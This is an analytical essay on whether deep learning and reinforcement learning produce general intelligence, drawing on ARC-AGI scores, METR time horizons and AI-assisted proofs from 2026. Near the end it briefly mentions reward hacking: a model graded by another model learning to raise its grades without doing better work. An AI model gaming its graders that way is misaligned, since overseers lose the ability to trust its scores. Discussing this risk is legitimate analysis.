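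Part of her explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network finds a statistical association that gives the right answers on a test without learning the skill the test was meant to measure. For example, machines had beaten people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark without being able to understand language in general. Tests also tend to leave out common sense, because people use it without noticing.

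If Mitchell is right, a forecaster can learn very little from a long run of superhuman game programs about when general intelligence will arrive. That removes one reason to expect it soon without giving a reason to expect it late. Mitchell herself called it an open debate whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

She says people wrongly hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as first steps toward general intelligence. Deep Blue and Watson did not grow into general systems. GPT-3 did lead to the general-purpose models OpenAI sells today, so her warning was wrong about the one system trained on broad data. She also expected the field's cycle of enthusiasm and collapse to continue, but there has been no collapse in the more than five years since.

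### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the author of the deep learning library Keras, thought that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that developers can buy as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. As a formula, with slightly simplified notation:

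I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

T is a task, and Avg_T is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value somebody places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

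Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P stands for priors, the part of that program's information that the system had before training. E stands for experience, the relevant information in the training that the system did not yet have. If the system fails to absorb a lesson and receives it again, the lesson counts twice. GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the part of the solution that cannot be worked out from the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

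Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it misclassifies the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. The simplest rule that fits past data sometimes leaves out information needed for later cases.

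Suppose two systems both reach the required skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4, it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 0.9, it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The first scores higher for the same skill because it needed less experience. AlphaZero does badly by this standard because it needed tens of millions of games and then played under the same rules it had trained on.

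Nobody can calculate I exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

### A puzzle from ARC

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver has to construct the matching output and get every square right. The puzzles use no language and assume only knowledge that people have from birth or gain very early in life, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, how to count small numbers and what symmetry looks like.

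In one published puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The tiny version below uses the same rule, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty square.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Demonstration 2 | B · · R | B R · · |
| Test | a column: R at the top, then · · and B at the bottom | ? |

"Move red three squares to the right" fits the first demonstration but not the second, where red moves two squares to the left. "Slide red along its row until it touches blue" fits both, but doesn't work on the test, where the squares form a column. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both demonstrations and also works on the test, where it gives · · R B, reading down. People tend to find this broader rule first because they already think in terms of objects that move and collide. A program that only searches for patterns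 in rows might fit both demonstrations and still fail the test.

Three people with high IQs solved all the ARC puzzles between them, but Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach the test. He also suggested that a machine that matched human results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this "highly speculative".

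### The scores

Systems that used very large amounts of computation eventually beat ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that people still found these easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24%. In December 2026 the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, ran his system offline on puzzles that nobody outside the foundation had seen. Competing systems must run on a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

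ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and their score depends on how many actions they take compared with humans. People can solve every game. The best models scored below 1% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

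Scores then rose very quickly. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that sends the model each new screen and carries information from one move to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Date of report | Standard harness | With provider adapter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
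| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

The cost is much higher than for the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a full run of the test cost $26,098 for the 62.7% score and $18,817 for the 99.9% score. Runs were cheaper when Astra reasoned more. With the standard harness at medium effort, it scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090, because it wasted more actions. Overall, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

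### What the rises show

Chollet's 2019 judgement that deep learning could not approach this kind of test was reasonable at the time but is now wrong, provided that "deep learning" includes networks that write and run programs. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) has a language model write and test candidate programs for each grid puzzle. It scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Chollet had himself recommended searching for programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, but he thought researchers would first have to design a special language for writing them.

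Marcus was also partly right that engineers should combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit variables and rules. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, and in combination with the leading neural solver from 2025 it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Explicit rules clearly help, but in the strongest systems a neural network produces them. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan with them. This looks a lot like the model-building that Lake and colleagues found missing in 2016, and it supports their expectation that networks might learn it.

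ARC Prize does not consider beating its tests to be proof of general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says each test measures part of the remaining gap. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require models to come up with new ideas. This position is consistent, but it does little to support the claim that these methods cannot produce general intelligence. Models have beaten each test within a few years, and the latest within months, as one would expect if the methods had no hard limit nearby.

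Chollet's 2019 paper contains a better reply. He wrote that nobody should use a test like ARC on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and language models have been trained on a large part of everything people have written. That knowledge increases P, the term for prior knowledge in his formula, so a system can score high with only modest intelligence. He also wanted puzzles that nobody could practise for in advance, but some developers now train their models on large numbers of artificial ones.

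Some evidence also supports a narrower reading of the scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, found that the systems of the time did not generalise robustly from one version of ARC to another, and that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. This concern is stronger for specialised competition entries than for Astra or Claude, which people mostly use for other work.

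### Learning after deployment

Critics still raise two objections that high scores do not resolve. One is that language models stop learning after release, because their weights normally stay fixed. Anything a model works out during a job remains only in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, or in files it has saved. A new employee usually stops repeating a mistake within a few months, but a model may go on making it until somebody adds a reminder or the developer trains a new version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* discusses a 2025 proposal by Steinbauer and colleagues that lists continual learning among six requirements for efficient general intelligence.

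A system can get far on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights. Frieder's agent learns each game by testing guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after its context window fills up and restarts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, though its weights do not change in response to the test games. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores with two settings, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that compacts a long history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

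Models can therefore pick up a new task and remember what they learned for at least as long as the task lasts. But their memory is fragile, and GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30 points when it has only its own notes. Notes also work best for things that are easy to put into words, such as the rules of a game, and a lot of professional skill is hard to put into words. An agent can score well on ARC-AGI-3 without playing its fiftieth game any better than its first, and Chollet's formula assumes, for simplicity, that the learner starts each task afresh. Neither therefore measures what an employee gains from a year in a job.

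Developers can also let the weights change during use. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small network from scratch on the demonstrations at test time, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. This works for a batch of puzzles, but it leaves open whether a large model could keep updating for months without damaging what it had already learned. The objection is now weak for jobs that last hours or days and leave good written records, but it remains serious for skills that people build up slowly and can't easily explain.

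### The number of examples

The other objection is that models need far more examples than people do. A person who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years. Developers train large language models on trillions. This comparison leaves out everything people learn by looking and touching, but it also overstates how many words they take in, and a gap of a thousand times or more is hard to explain away.

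Defenders of deep learning can reply that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for humans, so it is unfair to count human learning only from birth. Chollet thought it unlikely that people are born with large amounts of specifically human knowledge, because natural selection adds information to DNA very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. Evolution may have given people an efficient way of learning, which is what critics say deep learning lacks.

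Deep learning looks more efficient if one counts only the examples a model needs for each new task after pre-training. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra is already more efficient than most people at the ARC-AGI-3 games, because it works them out in fewer actions. Marcus was right that deep learning is "data hungry", but wrong to expect that it would therefore need thousands of examples of each new idea. A model needs most of its data only once, in pre-training, and can use what it learns there on every later task.

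Networks without pre-training have scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than a pre-trained model. Vakde's network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's pre-trained model scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. The systems also differ in size and design, so pre-training may not account for the whole gap. Vakde regards sample efficiency as the most important problem in AI and considers ARC unsolved by systems that use neither language models nor artificial training puzzles.

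Poor data efficiency is too weak an obstacle to support the claim that these methods do not produce general intelligence. It slows progress where examples are scarce or dangerous to collect, but where they are plentiful it only makes progress more expensive. Text on a wide range of subjects turned out to be plentiful, and it covers an enormous number of tasks.

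## How training on broad data produced general-purpose systems

Premise 1, that current methods learn one domain at a time, describes AlphaZero well but language models poorly, although both are trained by gradient descent. Networks have grown much larger since AlphaZero, but the most important change is the breadth of the training data. Each AlphaZero network trained on a single game, whereas a language model trains on text covering most of the subjects people write about.

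### One loss, many skills

For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, pre-training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The term p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gives to the actual token at position t after processing the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

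Suppose the text is a café receipt for three coffees at £2.80 each, and the next token is the total (treating "8.40" as one token). A network that has learned only that café bills are usually a few pounds might give the right total a probability of 0.01. A network that can multiply might give it 0.9, which cuts the loss at that point from 4.6 to 0.1. Although the loss formula has no term for arithmetic, learning arithmetic lowers the loss on every receipt, invoice and school exercise in the training data. Similarly, translation helps to predict a French sentence printed under its English original, and knowledge of chess helps to predict the next move in a game record. Since the number of weights is limited, a general method of addition is also a better use of them than a memorised list of sums.

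A skill lowers the loss in proportion to how often it comes up in the text and how much it improves predictions, so pre-training produces uneven ability from the start. Writing also leaves a lot out. Published proofs rarely include failed attempts, and a bread recipe can't convey how the dough should feel.

The loss also rewards imitation. If most writers make a certain mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. A network trained only this way has the same problem as the Go network that copied expert moves, although it copies people in thousands of fields.

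### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 answered 34.2% of three-digit addition problems correctly with no examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with several dozen. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the problems and found only 17, so memorization can't explain the result.

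Pre-training encourages this ability because the earlier part of a document usually helps predict the rest. A novel introduces its own characters, and a program defines its own functions. A network that works out a document's own patterns and continues them has a lower loss than one that relies only on patterns common to text in general.

Researchers understand a simple part of the mechanism quite well. Language models use an operation called attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, weighted by their relevance to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention components that continue repeated patterns. The first component records, at each position, which token came just before. The second finds a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and makes the network more likely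 to predict the token at that position. If an article has mentioned "Zelda Quimby" once, the network can then predict "Quimby" after the next "Zelda", even if the name never appeared in training. These components form during a short period of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply. The evidence that they cause the improvement is strong for small networks but only suggestive for large ones.

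Goertzel offered a practical sign of a narrow system: somebody usually has to reprogram it when the task changes slightly. With a language model, the user only has to rewrite the prompt. By that test, language models were no longer narrow by 2020, even though GPT-3 did many tasks poorly.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning on problems that have a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can check automatically. A common version works like this:

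1. The training program gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, perhaps eight, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer or passed tests and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
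5. Gradient descent makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath*, by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024). If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training depends on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

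Reinforcement learning with a checker removes the limit that imitation imposes, because the checker rewards any route to the right answer, including one that no person has written down. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a pre-trained model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began writing much longer solutions and going back to check earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of such checking.

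But a program that checks answers gives the model the same advantages AlphaZero had, an exact score and unlimited practice under fixed rules. If recent progress comes mainly from training with such programs, general-purpose models might be turning into specialists in tasks that a program can grade.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a further doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, before and after this kind of training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

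A made-up case with two problems shows why the choice of k matters.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model almost twice as good in a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

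Yue's team found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, both versions solved 19 problems, the original alone solved another four, and the trained version solved none that the original had missed. The team concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and narrows the range of solutions it tries.

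One weakness of the AIME comparison is that every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting any given answer. Yue's team read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes and found sound solutions to most of those problems, so luck doesn't explain the whole result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took the objection further by counting an attempt only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On that measure, the trained model was ahead at every k.

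*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia, tested whether the earlier training runs had been too short. The team trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in several fields. Its single-attempt score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points in logic puzzles. It also solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue's team would have predicted.

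The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish a 20-step job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. In principle the model could do the job before that training, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to notice. Yue's result is therefore a reasonable warning about short problems, but a weak basis for predicting what a trained model can do over a week of work.

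### How far the gains spread

Training on mathematics can improve a model's work in other fields, depending on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little in other fields. The team then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general ability. Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, which are already close to how it normally writes.

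How well reinforcement learning transfers also depends on the field it transfers to. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Mathematics, programming and science improved readily when the training problems came from other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved much only when the training included those fields. The team attributes the difference to pre-training having covered the first group well and the second poorly. If so, reinforcement learning spreads best to fields that pre-training has already covered well, and a model's breadth still depends mainly on its pre-training text.

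Industry trends also suggest that gains spread only partly from one kind of task to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused their training and a program can easily check the answers. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Training with verifiable rewards has therefore made systems somewhat narrower again, though a model trained this way can still translate a letter or explain a contract.

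### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. In a simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person, p(t) is the model's chance of success and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the chance is 50%. A model may finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes, because the hours refer to human work. The 50% threshold is also lenient. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 6 hours and 45 minutes.

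The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. An essay from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had found the same rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024. The essay forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly, but the pace had not dropped by November 2026.

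The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%.

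Long tasks are also expensive to set up and time. The tasks behind METR's original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Most of the tasks involve software, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) stressed that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. A 27-hour horizon in programming is little evidence of how well a model would handle nursing or negotiation tasks of the same length.

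### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of how far these methods can go. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says a language model first solved a fairly famous problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October, it released 706 significant results at once.

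OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

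On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how closely the number of primes below a given size follows a smooth formula. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

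These results rule out some versions of the claim that language models are inherently limited. The models can do more than recombine published solutions, since nobody had published a solution to any of these problems. They can also carry out long chains of reasoning, at least when a program can catch the errors.

Alpöge's part in the work was substantial, though. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end. The proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do with an expert directing it than of what it would have done alone.

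The same project shows how uneven the ability is. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but it can't measure whether an explanation is clear. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

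### Where the same models are weak

The contrast is sharpest between research that a program can check and research that calls for judgement. METR's November tests included some open-ended tasks of the second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for such work because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was the right choice.

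Even within AI companies, results vary greatly by type of task. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures that OpenAI published in November. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. The 46% figure implies that their horizon on this research work is a few hours at most, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests.

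*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly compares time horizons at an 80% success rate that forecasters extrapolated from models' benchmark scores with horizons based on data from real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates actual horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

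Those figures probably understate the models' abilities. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and an 80% threshold is very sensitive to this. If 15% of tasks have no solution, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The extrapolated horizons are also forecasts, not METR's measurements. Even a generous correction would still leave a large gap. The most likely reason is that real assignments are vaguer than test tasks and depend more on unwritten knowledge.

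Ordinary office work shows the same gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of overall capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In April 2026, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) reported that AI failed on more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That figure is probably out of date, because at METR's rate of progress time horizons have more than quadrupled since then, but Hong's result is recent.

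Nobody has recorded physical work on anything like the scale of text. The robotics company Generalist AI stated in *GEN-0* (2025) that it had collected about 270,000 hours of robots handling objects, one of the largest collections at the time. A person working 16 hours a day would need about 46 years to handle objects for that long, but hundreds of lifetimes to hear as many words as developers use to train a language model.

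Physical practice is also slower. A language model can write thousands of proofs at once, and a wrong proof does no harm. A robot learning to load a dishwasher takes minutes per attempt, somebody has to put the dishes back, and some will break. Simulators can make practice fast and harmless, but only for movements and materials they reproduce accurately. Judging the outcome usually takes a camera and another trained network, which makes the reward less reliable than a proof checker's. A model's success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about when it will be able to do a plumber's job.

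### What is left of the limits claim

Current models are general-purpose. One set of weights writes code, translates, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games, including those in ARC-AGI-3. Developers built these models with deep learning and reinforcement learning, so the strong reading of premise 1, that the methods themselves confine a system to one domain, is false. The weak reading was true when critics wrote about AlphaZero, but it no longer describes how the leading companies train their systems.

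Models that fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff are not generally intelligent, however many conjectures they have proved. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Today's models are very general. Their intelligence is superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others, and their autonomy is limited mainly by how often they make mistakes when unsupervised.

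Goertzel argued in 2023 that incrementally improving language models was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with realistically obtainable computing power. He allowed that a future model with radically new components might be different. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards hardly counts as such a component, since it still trains the same kind of network by gradient descent, so his judgement applies to today's models. He listed limited multi-step reasoning and a lack of fundamental creativity among the weaknesses of the 2023 models, and both have largely disappeared in mathematics. His conclusion could still be right, because no language model has yet reached general intelligence.

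A more defensible version of the limits claim is that these methods produce great skill only where there is plenty of recorded human work or a reliable automatic check, and that reproducing the rest of human thinking will take a new idea. The evidence from judgement tasks and office work fits this version well. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and transfer experiments suggest that some of what a model learns from checkable problems carries over to other tasks.

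Developers can also extend rewards to work that is harder to check, such as essays or plans, by having one model grade another's output against written criteria. But the model being graded may learn to get higher grades without doing better work, much as KataGo's attackers learned to exploit its blind spots without becoming good at Go. If better graders solve that problem, general intelligence may not require any ideas beyond deep learning and reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the limits claim could be true for work that depends on judgement, even though it has failed for mathematics.

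## Why profit was expected to favour narrow systems

Premise 3 of the argument is that investors fund systems that do a single job. Some of the argument's supporters expected this to continue even after deep learning made general-purpose systems possible, because narrow systems looked cheaper to make and easier to sell.

A bank that wants to stop payments on stolen cards shows the advantages of a narrow system. Its records show which payments customers later disputed, so it has years of training examples with right answers. A network that only scores payments can be small. To test it, the bank can leave last month's payments out of the training data and compare the network's scores with what happened. The bank also knows how much it loses to fraud each year, so it can work out what a better detector is worth before paying for one. The developer of a general system has to gather data on almost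 everything, cannot list all the requests it ought to test, and spends most of the money before it knows who the customers will be.

Larger models also cost more per use. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes, so a network with 100 billion weights does about a thousand times as much work per token as one with 100 million. The extra work takes chips and electricity and usually delays the answer, which matters when a shopper is waiting at a till. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

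### Hanson's argument from tools

Robin Hanson thinks that most of the value of tools lies in specific ones, which is a broader reason to favour narrow systems. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said that the same pattern holds in industry, education, what people learn at work and even the advantages some nations have over others. He described it as a power law, with a few very large items and a great many small ones. Suppose there are 10,000 tools, and the second most valuable is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top ten would then account for about 30% of the total value, and the other 9,990 for about 70%.

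Hanson argued that if most of the value is in small tools, most improvements are to small tools, so progress comes in many small steps. He gave the example of locomotives, where the performance of the best one in service has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. He thought human brains are smart mainly because they have many powerful modules that are not fully general, so he expected intelligence to follow a similar pattern. He allowed that a few very large discoveries might remain, but saw little reason to believe that intelligence was simple enough for that.

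*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes Hanson's argument about pace. Hanson points out that citations in every academic field are spread over many papers, with the most cited papers making up a fairly small share. The reply counters that this is equally true of mathematics, yet Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture appeared suddenly in 2002, after a century in which nobody knew how close a proof was. Its author also disagrees with Hanson about the nature of intelligence but leaves out the reasons, so the reply does not answer the argument about tools.

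Language models suggest that narrow products wouldn't follow even if Hanson is right that intelligence consists of thousands of small skills, because a single pre-training run can teach a model thousands of them together. His observation is about where tools are useful, and it leaves open whether customers get them from one supplier or a thousand. Computers are a good precedent. Most of their value comes from specific programs, such as accounting software and word processors, but offices replaced their adding machines and typewriters with one kind of machine that runs both kinds of program.

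### A thousand networks against one

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund, names two main obstacles to general intelligence: networks forget old skills as they learn new ones, and they struggle to extract causes and formulas from observations. Its author thought both would probably be overcome within five to ten years, but bet that a thousand different narrow networks would still outperform a single AGI, given equal training data, computing power and memory, and a real business or military objective. The author reasoned that the AGI would need more training and more checks on its behaviour, take longer to answer and use thousands of times more computing.

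The argument for narrow systems is most persuasive when the tasks have little in common. A chess network and a Go network lose little by training separately, because knowing one game's openings doesn't help with the other's. But networks that read contracts, answer customers' letters or summarise medical notes all have to learn English. If a thousand such networks split one training budget equally, each has to learn it from a thousandth of the data, while a general system learns it once from all of the data.

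Comparing the networks with a single AGI also leaves out an advantage of general systems. A company that has trained a general model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy can take whichever request comes next. A network that handles only tax questions is idle for much of the year and overloaded just before the filing deadline.

The author also predicted that people would prove AGI possible but never bother to use it, because narrow systems would do nearly everything people were comfortable with and avoid the risk of a takeover. Part of the reasoning was that a deployed network cannot remember which steps of a plan it has completed, because its weights stay fixed. But general-purpose models with fixed weights already get round this by saving notes, so fixed weights do not give narrow systems a special advantage or do much to prevent planning.

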